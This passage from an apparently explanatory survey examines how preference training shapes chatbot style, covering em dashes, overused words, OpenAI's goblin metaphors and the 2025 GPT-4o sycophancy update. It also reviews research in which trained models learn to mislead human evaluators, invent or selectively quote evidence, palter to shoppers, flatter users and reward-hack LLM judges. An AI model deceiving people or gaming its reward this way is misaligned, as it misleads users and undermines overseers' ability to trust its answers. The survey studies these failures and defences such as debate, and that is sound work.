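| Gemma 2 9B | 2.46 | 2.67 | 3.21 |

The add-on relied mainly on style in both models, and almost entirely on style in the smaller one. But the preference data may have contained other things to learn. When the team trained a new add-on that couldn't change the style features, the 9B model reached a loss of 2.62, nearly as low as before. Style may have been just the easiest way to lower the loss. With the new add-ons, the models also scored higher on a truthfulness test, by 4.0 points for the smaller model and 0.7 for the larger.

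The experiment differed from ordinary training. It used a variant of DPO with no KL penalty, and the resulting models wrote incoherent text. The 9B model's win rate on a chat benchmark fell from 34.7% to 0.2%. This setup may have pushed style features to extremes that a normal training run would never reach. The style category also included features such as punctuation in computer code, and the sorting of features into categories agreed only moderately with human labels.

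### From known preferences to new ones

A policy can also learn the general habit of exploiting a reward model. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a model with this habit at Anthropic so that researchers could practice detecting hidden goals. They first trained Llama 3.3 70B on invented documents describing about 50 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then applied DPO to pairs in which the chosen answers exploited more of the biases, leaving five biases out of the pairs.

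DPO made the model exploit the five omitted biases more often too, while fine-tuning only on the high-reward answers made it exploit them less. But the DPO result required a lot of preparation. The model had read about every bias, including those five, and the instructions used to produce many of the training answers told it to maximize the reward model's score. An ordinary policy that learns to use bold text has no such description connecting bold text with the reward model's other preferences.

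### What carries over to commercial training

Small experiments are good for establishing causes because researchers can start from the same model each time, change only the reward and see what the policy learns. But researchers can't use them to predict how strong a habit will be in a commercial chatbot, because companies seldom publish their reward scores or β values. Model size may also matter. In Ferrao and colleagues' study, disabling an average style feature did 37 times as much damage as disabling an average alignment feature in the 2B model, but only about six times as much in the 9B model.

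Commercial training also combines many rewards and stages, which can strengthen or weaken a habit. In Tülu 3, for example, "rather than" didn't become consistently more common after preference training.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents one case in which a stylistic reward led the company's commercial models to start mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. The word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers after the release of GPT-5.1. Answers to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality made up only 2.5% of the total but contained two-thirds of the mentions, so goblins were about 78 times as common per answer with that personality as without it.

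OpenAI compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same training tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. As in the moral arguments, the reward favored words that nobody had asked for.

Creature words also spread to answers the reward didn't apply to. As they became more common under the Nerdy instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI also found many such words in the example answers used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. Reusing a model's answers this way makes a feature more common in the next model from the start, much as replacing the reference model did in iterative DPO.

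OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had that personality. OpenAI could trace the cause because it had the scores for the answers its models wrote during training, whereas outside researchers have only the finished models' answers.

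## What released models write

To work out why a released chatbot favors a word or sentence pattern, outside researchers compare its text with human writing on the same subject. If the developer has also released an earlier version of the model, they compare the chatbot's text with that version's too.

### Grammar and vocabulary

For *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), Reinhart, Markey and colleagues collected 12,000 human texts, including academic articles, news, fiction and film scripts. They gave six models about 500 words of each text and asked for 500 more in the same style, tone and diction. They compared each result with the next 500 words of the original text, using 66 features of grammar and wording that the linguist Douglas Biber developed to describe registers.

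Two of the models were base versions of Llama 3, which Meta had trained only to continue text. Two were Instruct versions, which Meta had trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The other two were GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini.

GPT-4o used present participial clauses ("Citing the cost, the council postponed the vote") 5.3 times as often as people did. It used nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development", 2.1 times as often, and passives without a named agent about half as often. The Instruct versions of Llama also overused participial clauses and these nouns, while the base versions stayed closer to human rates. Larger models were no closer to human writing than smaller ones.

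Vocabulary followed the same pattern. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did and "tapestry" 155 times as often. "Tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts. A simple classifier could distinguish base Llama's texts from human ones about 75% of the time, while classifiers for the other models were usually right more than 93% of the time.

These results suggest that the distinctive style comes mostly from the training that follows the base model. Part of the difference may come from the task, since base models learn to continue passages. The later training also combines supervised examples with preference training, and Reinhart and colleagues say they can't narrow down the cause further because developers don't publish the details. The assistants also didn't all change in the same direction. The GPT-4o models used words like "barely" and "nearly" more than people did, while the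 Llama models used them less.

*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) compared text from frontier models with paraphrases made by translating it into another language and back. The models overused several constructions that slow readers down, including rare word sequences, nouns turned into verbs, and clauses that leave out "that", as in "the report the team wrote". The effects were smaller in essays than in conversations.

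According to *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why* (Physics arXiv Blog, 2026), the researchers think that training for mathematics, code and reasoning favors dense text over text that is easy to follow. They don't blame a taste for ornate prose. If they are right, a reward for correct answers could change a model's style even if no rater preferred the result.

### Overused words and raters' choices

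In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) tested whether people prefer the words that assistants overuse. They first had the base and Instruct versions of a small Llama 3.2 model complete 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 uses per million words in the base model's text to 124.9 in the Instruct model's. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4, although the base model used it only once or twice in total. The Instruct model used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and 813 of them were also more common in its text than in the real abstracts.

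For the second step, the researchers had the Instruct model write hundreds of versions of 50 abstracts. They scored each version by how many of the overused words it contained, giving more weight to words with larger increases. They chose 30 pairs of versions that were similar in length but far apart in score. They left out any version containing the best-known overused words, such as "delve", because readers might already have learned to dislike those words.

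The researchers recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because technology companies often hire raters there. After they removed people who failed attention checks or answered too fast, 4,039 ratings remained. Raters chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

Training could still turn this small preference into a strong habit. A 52.4% preference corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap of about 0.10. If β is 0.05, the formula for the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the preferred version by about seven.

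But the evidence for the preference is weaker than it looks. A simple test gave a p-value below 0.01, but it treated all the ratings as independent even though each person rated up to 20 pairs. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between abstracts. It gave the same 52.4%, but they compared this with zero rather than with 50%, which would be an even split. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, which puts the estimate only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, for a p-value of roughly 0.13.

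However, raters chose the version with more overused words only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, and 54.5% of the time when it didn't. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out and put people off. They also note that the preferred versions could differ in sentence patterns they didn't measure. The experiment makes it plausible that raters encourage some overused words, but it doesn't explain the increase in any particular one.

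### Explanations for the em dash

The em dash is the best-known sign of AI writing, and people have offered different explanations for it. According to 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a podcast host that the company had deliberately added more em dashes because users liked them, and had ended up with too many. The program also quotes Sean Goedecke, who attributes the habit to the older printed books that AI companies scanned for training data.

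*The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) gives a third explanation for why models use em dashes. Much of the text that models learn from uses Markdown, where dashes mark boundaries between items. A model that learns to divide text this way can still use em dashes when a user asks for plain prose, because they are also ordinary punctuation.

Freeburg asked twelve models for essays on ten everyday topics. GPT-4.1 used 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.09, and two Llama models used none. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.23 and ranged from 0.33 to 17.12. When Freeburg told the models to avoid Markdown, nearly all the headings, bullets and bold text disappeared, but GPT-4.1 still used 9.1 em dashes per 1,000 words.

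Freeburg also compared the base and Instruct versions of a small Llama model. The base version used 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words and the Instruct version used none. Freeburg concludes that the tendency exists before preference training, which can then strengthen or remove it. But 0.49 is well below the human average, so the base model shows no tendency to overuse dashes. The differences between companies could also come from their training texts or supervised examples. Outsiders can't rule this out because they can't test the base versions of GPT-4.1 or Claude.

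### Fewer em dashes, more corrections

Newer models use far fewer em dashes. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study for the digital marketing agency Graphite, compared 10,000 human articles from before ChatGPT with 90,000 articles on the same topics by nine GPT, Claude and Gemini models. GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 88% less often than the human writers, but it used corrective phrases, such as "rather than" and "not just", about 12 times as often.

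Graphite, a marketing agency, has a commercial interest in attention to AI writing, but it has published its articles and counts for anyone to check. A separate study by The Economist also found a fall in em dashes. The newspaper had chatbots from four companies write versions of its articles from summaries. In results that Gruber (2026) quotes, only Claude used more em dashes than human writers, and ChatGPT used markedly fewer.

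In October, Graphite's *AI Tells: Opus 5.5 Update* (2026) added Claude Opus 5.5. Graphite defines a "tell" as a word, phrase or sentence pattern that a model uses at least twice as often as people do, subject to a minimum frequency. The table uses figures from Franzen's *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (2026).

| Measure | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Change |
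|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes per 1,000 words | 2.92 | 0.015 | −99% |
| Score for "mannered prose" (human articles: 6.65) | 16.75 | 10.57 | −37% |
| Difference from human word use | 0.064 | 0.052 | −19% |
| Number of tells | 2,666 | 2,548 | −4% |

Opus 5.5 nearly stopped using em dashes but had almost as many tells as Opus 5. It used "rather than simply" 32 times as often as people do and "this matters" 116 times as often. Individual habits changed a lot between versions. Opus 5 used "is genuinely" 26 times as often as Opus 5.5, which used "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5. Astra had slightly more tells than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the two shared only 45% of the tells found in either.

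Suppressing one habit therefore leaves most of the others in place. It is less clear whether it makes the others more common, but it could if they serve the same purpose. Suppose a model makes ten contrasts in an essay, six with a dash ("a tool — not a cure") and four with "rather than". If its developer penalizes dashes but the reward still favors contrasts, the model may write all ten with "rather than". The phrase would become 2.5 times as common even though the preference for contrasts hadn't changed.

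Graphite's figures are compatible with this, but they don't test it. Successive model versions differ in many ways besides any penalty for dashes, and Druck told Franzen he was only guessing when he suggested that developers target well-known signs of AI writing. A proper test would be to train two copies of the same model, penalize dashes in only one, and count the contrasts in the output of both.

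The study also used one fixed prompt and asked for articles, so its ratios may not apply to chat. A language model, Claude Opus 5, gave the scores for mannered prose. A count of tells gives the same weight to a phrase used at twice the human rate as to one used at 116 times that rate, so a 4% fall in the count doesn't measure how much readers would notice.

### Why counts can't identify the cause

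A released model's habits depend on the text it first learned from, the example answers it later imitated, the rewards it trained on, and any system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the developer adds to each conversation. If each step multiplies the odds of a habit, then:

odds in the released model = odds in the base model × effect of examples × effect of reward × effect of system prompt

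Suppose 80% of a chatbot's answers contain a certain phrase (odds of 4 to 1). The base model might have used the phrase in 20% of answers (odds of 1 to 4), in which case training multiplied the odds by 16. The reward could have caused the whole increase, the training examples could have caused it, or each could have multiplied the odds by 4. Counting more of the chatbot's answers would make the 80% more precise but wouldn't show which of these happened.

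Each factor requires a different comparison:

| Possible source | Comparison that would isolate it | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Base models trained on different texts | Developers, or researchers with enough computing power |
| Supervised examples | The model before and after it imitates them | Anyone, if the developer releases both versions |
| Reward | Training runs with and without the reward, or scores for similar answers with and without the habit | Usually only the developer |
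| System prompt | The same model with and without the prompt | Anyone who can use the model without it |

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often OLMo 3, an open model, sycophantically agreed with users after each stage of training. The rate more than doubled after direct preference optimization and stayed high after training with verifiable rewards.

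Even this doesn't show that a rater liked agreement. For half of the two main sets of preference pairs, the developers simply labeled a large Qwen model's answers as chosen and a small one's as rejected. Training on those pairs alone produced more sycophantic agreement than training on the pairs a GPT model judged. A policy can apparently learn a habit from the contrast between two models, even if no judge chose the answers that show it.

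Supervised examples can also have lasting effects. Tülu 3 learned habits from its supervised examples, and *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked them through the later training stages. Some became stronger and others weaker, in no pattern the researchers could predict, but they generally didn't disappear.

Another difficulty is that models whose training is open may not have the habit being studied. Peng and colleagues found that five commercial models, whose training they couldn't examine, used the Mandarin "not X, but Y" 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as people did. They could follow the phrase through the training of open models, but ten of twelve open models from various training stages used it less than about half as often as people. The human rate is uncertain because it comes from only 38 uses.

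### Goblins and system prompts

When OpenAI investigated its models' goblin metaphors, it had to separate the effect of a prompt from the effect of a reward. The Nerdy personality's system prompt told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language", which the company says partly explained the odd metaphors. The prompt alone could therefore have produced a high count of these words among Nerdy users, but it wouldn't explain why the reward favored them or why they spread to other answers.

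The search also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were overused, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to keep GPT-5.5 from mentioning goblins. An outsider who counted goblins in Codex's output would measure the combined effect of the trained habit and the instruction, and might conclude that the habit had gone.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

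OpenAI has also linked a change in tone to a reward. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update on April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. That can happen even if the main signal itself doesn't change. For example, if flattery lowers the main score by 0.4 but raises the user-feedback score by 0.6, and the two scores are added, flattery raises the total by 0.2.

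| Weight on main score | Weight on user feedback | Effect of flattery on total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −0.40 |
| 70% | 30% | −0.10 |
| 50% | 50% | +0.10 |

Somewhere between the second and third rows, the reward begins to favor flattery, and training can then amplify it.

OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. The model did well on its standard evaluations, but none of OpenAI's evaluations tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but users in a small trial seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just added to the reward. If users rate flattery highly, it will look like an improvement in any test based on their ratings.

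This account is less conclusive than the one about goblins. OpenAI called it an early assessment and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the change. The update also included newer data and changes to memory, and OpenAI didn't report retraining the model without the new reward. OpenAI first changed the system prompt, late on Sunday, April 27, before fully returning to the older version, so for a short time users were talking to the same trained model under different instructions.

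### Llama 4 and the arena

In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with a score of 1417 on LMArena, the voting site now called Arena. Meta attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was different from the model people could download. The site then published more than 2,000 of the votes and said Meta should have made clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (both statements quoted in Willison, *Llama 4*, 2025).

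The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the customized model wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoji. It ranked second, or fifth with style control, which corrected for length and formatting. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when the site tested it a few days later, so style control accounted for only a small part of the difference in rank. Tone and emoji may explain some of the rest. The difference in votes may also have been modest, since many chatbots had similar scores.

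Meta told reporters that the arena model was a version optimized for chat, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Meta didn't say whether the style came from a reward model, example answers or a system prompt.

Selection could also have contributed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private models on the site in March 2025, just before the release. A company that keeps the variant with the most votes is applying best-of-n sampling to whole models, so the style that voters like can win even if no variant was trained on their votes. Chance also raises the winning variant's score. If 27 equally good variants had measured scores that varied randomly with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best would score about 20 points above the average.

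## Whether the preferred wording persuades at the expense of truth

Arena's voters often chose the long, heavily formatted answers of Meta's customized Llama 4, but their votes don't show whether those answers were right. Training a model on a preference for certain wording may be harmless, or it may make the model sound right when it is wrong. Three claims about this, each stronger than the last, need different evidence.

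| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Wording changes the score when the content stays the same | Pairs of answers that differ only in wording |
| Wording can outweigh correctness | Pairs in which a wrong answer has the favored wording and a right one lacks it |
| Training on the score makes a model better at convincing people than at being right | Versions of a model from before and after training, questions with known answers, and people who judge the model's answers without seeing the key |

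The rewriting experiments showed that wording alone changes scores, and there is good evidence that it can outweigh correctness. Many reward models choose the wrong answer in RM-Bench's Hard setting, and adding a hedge to a right answer often lowers its score below a wrong answer's. But those experiments involve no readers, so they don't test whether the favored wording persuades people, and a policy that learns this wording could also become more accurate.

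An approval rate isn't enough to test the claim about convincing people, because approval can rise for two reasons:

approval = (share right × acceptance of right answers) + (share wrong × acceptance of wrong answers)

Suppose a model is right half the time, and people accept 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, so they approve of 60% of its answers overall. Approval rises to 70% if training makes the model right 75% of the time, but also if accuracy stays the same and people start accepting 60% of its wrong answers. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that people accept, distinguishes the two cases.

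### Persuasive text and LLM judges

LLM judges give wrong answers too much credit when the text around them is persuasive. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added persuasive language to wrong solutions from six math benchmarks, and all 14 judges gave inflated scores. A higher score narrows the gap between a wrong solution and a right one, though it doesn't necessarily put the wrong one ahead.

Text can sometimes persuade a language model without making sense. In *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), one language model tried to change another's answer. It succeeded 46.3% of the time without showing its reasoning and 65.8% of the time when it showed it. Meaningless or repetitive text of the same length worked about as well as the reasoning, or better. Content still had some effect, because success fell to 32.4% when the reasoning came from a different model.

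However, a calm, plausible explanation may mislead judges as much as an openly persuasive one. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 41 kinds of misleading explanation on judges that assess answers about images. Three language models rated how much persuasive rhetoric each kind contained, from neutral description to text full of emotional appeals and similar devices. The raters agreed closely with one another, but their ratings had almost no correlation with how far the judges went wrong (0.04 at most).

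These results are consistent with each other if judges respond mainly to anything that looks like support. That would make them easy to mislead with either padding or a sober explanation. However, none of the experiments trained a model against the judges, and the audience in each was another model.

### Human evaluators before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) directly tested the claim about convincing people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained a small Llama model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and they trained a small coding model to write programs.

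For the story questions, separate runs used two different reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programming problems, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

Thirty-five experienced readers and ten engineering and computer science students then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task. Readers could consult a story of about 5,000 tokens but had only three minutes per question, too little time to read it all. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Everyone earned more for correct judgments.

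| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward from judged arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, reward from Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, so the extra approval came mostly from wrong answers. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on two-option questions, compared with 50% for guessing. Their effort hadn't dropped, since they used the full three minutes on both versions of the story answers and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

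The evaluators' comments suggest why they accepted more errors. Before training, the model often contradicted itself or gave irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it invented or quoted selectively was more convincing. These are mainly changes in content and reasoning, and Wen and colleagues didn't measure bold text, contrasts or hedges.

### A dispute about the experiment

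In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found two problems in the code for the story questions. The policy received only about the first 482 tokens of each story. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but not the story.

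Under these conditions, the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't reward it for doing so. The policy could only improve how convincing its arguments sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the training with the Arena-based reward, giving the full story to both models. They also used a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

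In a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers replied that shortening text is common in training. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long document, and they stand by their claim.

The reply is reasonable about the reward model, since raters often can't check what they read. It is less convincing about the policy, because a developer would normally make sure a model has the information it needs to answer. The experiment is good evidence that training can teach persuasion when neither the policy nor the reward model can identify the right answer, but weak evidence about how often this happens when they can. Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three cases and didn't repeat the human study, so they haven't shown that people would be better at judging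 the corrected model's answers.

The programming result has a similar problem, because about 30% of the problem descriptions were cut short. It is also weak evidence about preferences for wording, because the reward came from two simple tests, not a reward model.

### Assistants trained to satisfy shoppers

In *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the model sometimes had the relevant facts and misreported them anyway. The researchers studied small Llama models before and after training on users' immediate satisfaction. In 1,200 invented shopping scenarios, the assistant could look up a product's features, but the shopper could see only its price. Each scenario had three versions, in which the assistant's information confirmed that the product had the feature the shopper wanted, ruled it out, or left the matter open.

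| Assistant's information | Claims the feature, before training | Claims the feature, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

During the same training, the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%. An assistant that told every shopper what they wanted to hear would produce a similar pattern.

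The researchers also asked whether the model had become confused about the facts. They estimated its belief from the probability it gave to each option in a multiple-choice question, and compared this with what it told the shopper:

index = 1 − |correlation between the model's belief and its claims|

The index is 0.1 when the model's statements have a correlation of 0.9 with its own estimates, and 1 when the two are unrelated. It rose by about 0.29 after training, so the statements had become less connected to the estimates. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech made without regard for the truth.

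Liang and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each of four kinds of misleading language worsened the shopper's purchase, adjusting for the other three. Negative numbers in the last two columns mean a worse outcome.

| Kind of language | Increase after training | Effect on outcome, before | Effect on outcome, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric (flowery wording with no substance) | 39.8% | 0.11 (not significant) | 0.08 (not significant) |
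| Weasel words (vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement) | 26.8% | −0.15 | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Paltering (true statements chosen to mislead) | 57.8% | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | −0.58 | −0.53 |

Empty rhetoric, the closest of the four to pure style, became much more common but did no measurable harm. The harm came from omitting important facts and making unsupported claims. Praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks is paltering, and it would mislead an investor even in plain prose.

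The result has some weaknesses. A language model assigned the labels, and people given the same task agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance. The regression also adds the four effects together, so it can't detect flowery wording that does no harm alone but makes a false claim easier to believe. On two other sets of questions, one political, each of the four kinds of language increased by only about 4% to 10%.

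### Longer explanations and readers' confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested wording more directly in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Their 301 participants read answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. In the main experiment on wording, 179 of them read explanations that varied in length and in stated confidence, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure". For one model, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The briefest version gave only the answer and the level of confidence, in a median of about nine words.

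Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at recognizing errors. The researchers measured error recognition as the chance that a reader would rate a right answer as more likely to be correct than a wrong one, where 0.5 is a coin flip. It was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest, too small a difference to mean much. A reward model that favored longer answers would therefore also favor answers that people trust more than they should. The extra words did give reasons for the answer, so they weren't just padding.

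Readers responded to stated confidence, and this could help them judge whether an answer was right. The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers fairly well, at about 0.75 to 0.78 on the same scale, while readers of ordinary explanations scored only about 0.59 to 0.60. When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" when the probability was low, readers' estimates followed the model's accuracy more closely.

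A reward model that penalizes every hedge would discourage the wording that produced this improvement. Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' estimates, but it didn't make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate, probably because they knew too little about the subjects to find a better answer.

### Selecting replies that change minds

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, built a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models and rated their agreement with a position before and after. The researchers used language models, checked against professional fact-checkers, to assess the accuracy of 466,769 claims.

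Best-of-n sampling with the reward model, choosing from at least 12 replies at each turn, made two open Llama models move opinions by an extra 2.32 percentage points but lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Fine-tuning the same models on persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.89 points and didn't clearly change persuasion.

The reward model reduced accuracy only slightly, but Hackenburg and colleagues found a much larger drop between two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version moved opinions 3.50 points more than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate fell by 12.53 points. The two versions were thought to be the same size, so the difference probably came from OpenAI's later training. Outsiders can't tell whether a reward used in that training caused it.

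The experiments also compared randomly assigned rhetorical strategies. An instruction to use facts and evidence moved opinions most, by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. Some strategies from persuasion research did worse than the simple instruction, including moral reframing, which presents an issue in terms of the listener's values.

Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. Differences in the number of claims explained an estimated 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions. The more claims the models made, the less accurate those claims tended to be. When the March GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

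False claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccuracy may instead be a side effect of asking a model for more facts than it reliably knows.

The number of claims leaves much of the reward model's effect unexplained. The model selected replies with 1.15 more claims per conversation on average. At 0.30 points per claim, that would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The rest could come from more relevant claims, better arguments or more appealing wording, but the experiment didn't separate these possibilities.

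### What changes when an opponent can reply

Persuasiveness can also help people find the truth if someone argues for the other side. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges answered questions about stories they couldn't read. In a debate, two copies of a language model that had read the story argued for opposite answers. In the comparison, called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could question the model.

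| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

When Khan and colleagues selected more persuasive arguments, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate with a single consultant. The arithmetic of consultancy explains part of the difference:

accuracy = ½ × (acceptance when the consultant is right) + ½ × (1 − acceptance when the consultant is wrong)

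Suppose a consultant argues for the right answer half the time and for a wrong one the other half. If the judge accepts 80% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, the judge's accuracy is 60%. If the consultant becomes more persuasive and those rates rise to 95% and 90%, accuracy falls to 52.5%. If the consultant always persuades the judge, accuracy is 50%, the same as chance.

In a debate, both sides can use the same persuasive wording. Suppose the evidence for the right answer is worth one point more than the evidence for the wrong one, and polished wording adds two points to each side. The gap is still one point, so under the Bradley-Terry formula the judge chooses correctly 73% of the time. An opponent can also widen the gap by pointing out a false claim or supplying a missing fact. When a reward model scores a single answer, there is no opponent to offset the persuasive wording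 or correct errors.

These advantages depend on the setting. Khan and colleagues limited the length of arguments and used a program to mark which quotations came from the story. They point out that without such a check, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that the advantage of debate shrinks when judges can read the passage, so some of the advantage comes from debaters finding evidence for the judges.

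Newer studies have tested debate without a hidden text. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), LLM judges did up to 19 percentage points better with debate than with consultancy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues studied 507 people's judgments about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. About half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic.

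Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Judging from the percentages, the groups probably had only about 90 and 80 people, so the nine-point gap in final accuracy could be due to chance. Among LLM judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop was not quite statistically significant.

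### Training with a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether an opponent also helps during training. They trained a Gemini model to solve math problems, using the verdicts of a weaker Gemini judge as the reward. The judge read only the solution in one version, and in the other it also read a critique written by the model being trained, which got a higher reward for its critique when the judge rejected the solution.

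With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The judge's verdicts also became less related to whether the answers were right. The policy had learned to use authoritative language and unsupported claims, and the judge's checks had become shorter and more superficial. This is the clearest evidence that training on a score can reward persuasive answers over correct ones, although the judge in this case was a language model.

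With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic recovered about 45% of the difference. Accuracy with the critic also stayed near its peak, which is more useful because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

Showing the judge two solutions side by side didn't have this benefit. The policy exploited the judge even faster than when the judge read one at a time, because the judge's choices depended on things other than correctness. Preference pairs have the same limitation, since neither answer responds to the other.

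The critic could exploit the judge as well. Without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time because the judge favored long text. At 150 words, the highest limit tested, it used more bold text and emphatic language. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic often bluffed, and accuracy held up better if the solution's author could answer the critique. An opponent's reply is therefore useful only if the judge can still tell whether an objection is valid, however forcefully it is worded.

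### Layout that makes errors easier to find

Clear structure can help readers catch mistakes. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the model tended to divide its code into small, named functions before training, and evaluators could read these to find the error. After training, its incorrect programs had fewer such functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed.

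The researchers read examples and measured the code's complexity, but they didn't give evaluators the same program in two layouts. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the training setup's limit of 384 tokens per program is another reason for the dense code. But the finding agrees with the research on teaching materials, in which headings and similar signals improved learning.

Structure doesn't automatically help an LLM judge. When Kenton and colleagues told the policy to write its solutions in numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and fell faster than without the instruction. They suspect that following the format used capacity the model needed for the math, so the result may have more to do with how the model writes solutions than with how the judge checks them.

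### How far form accounts for the persuasion

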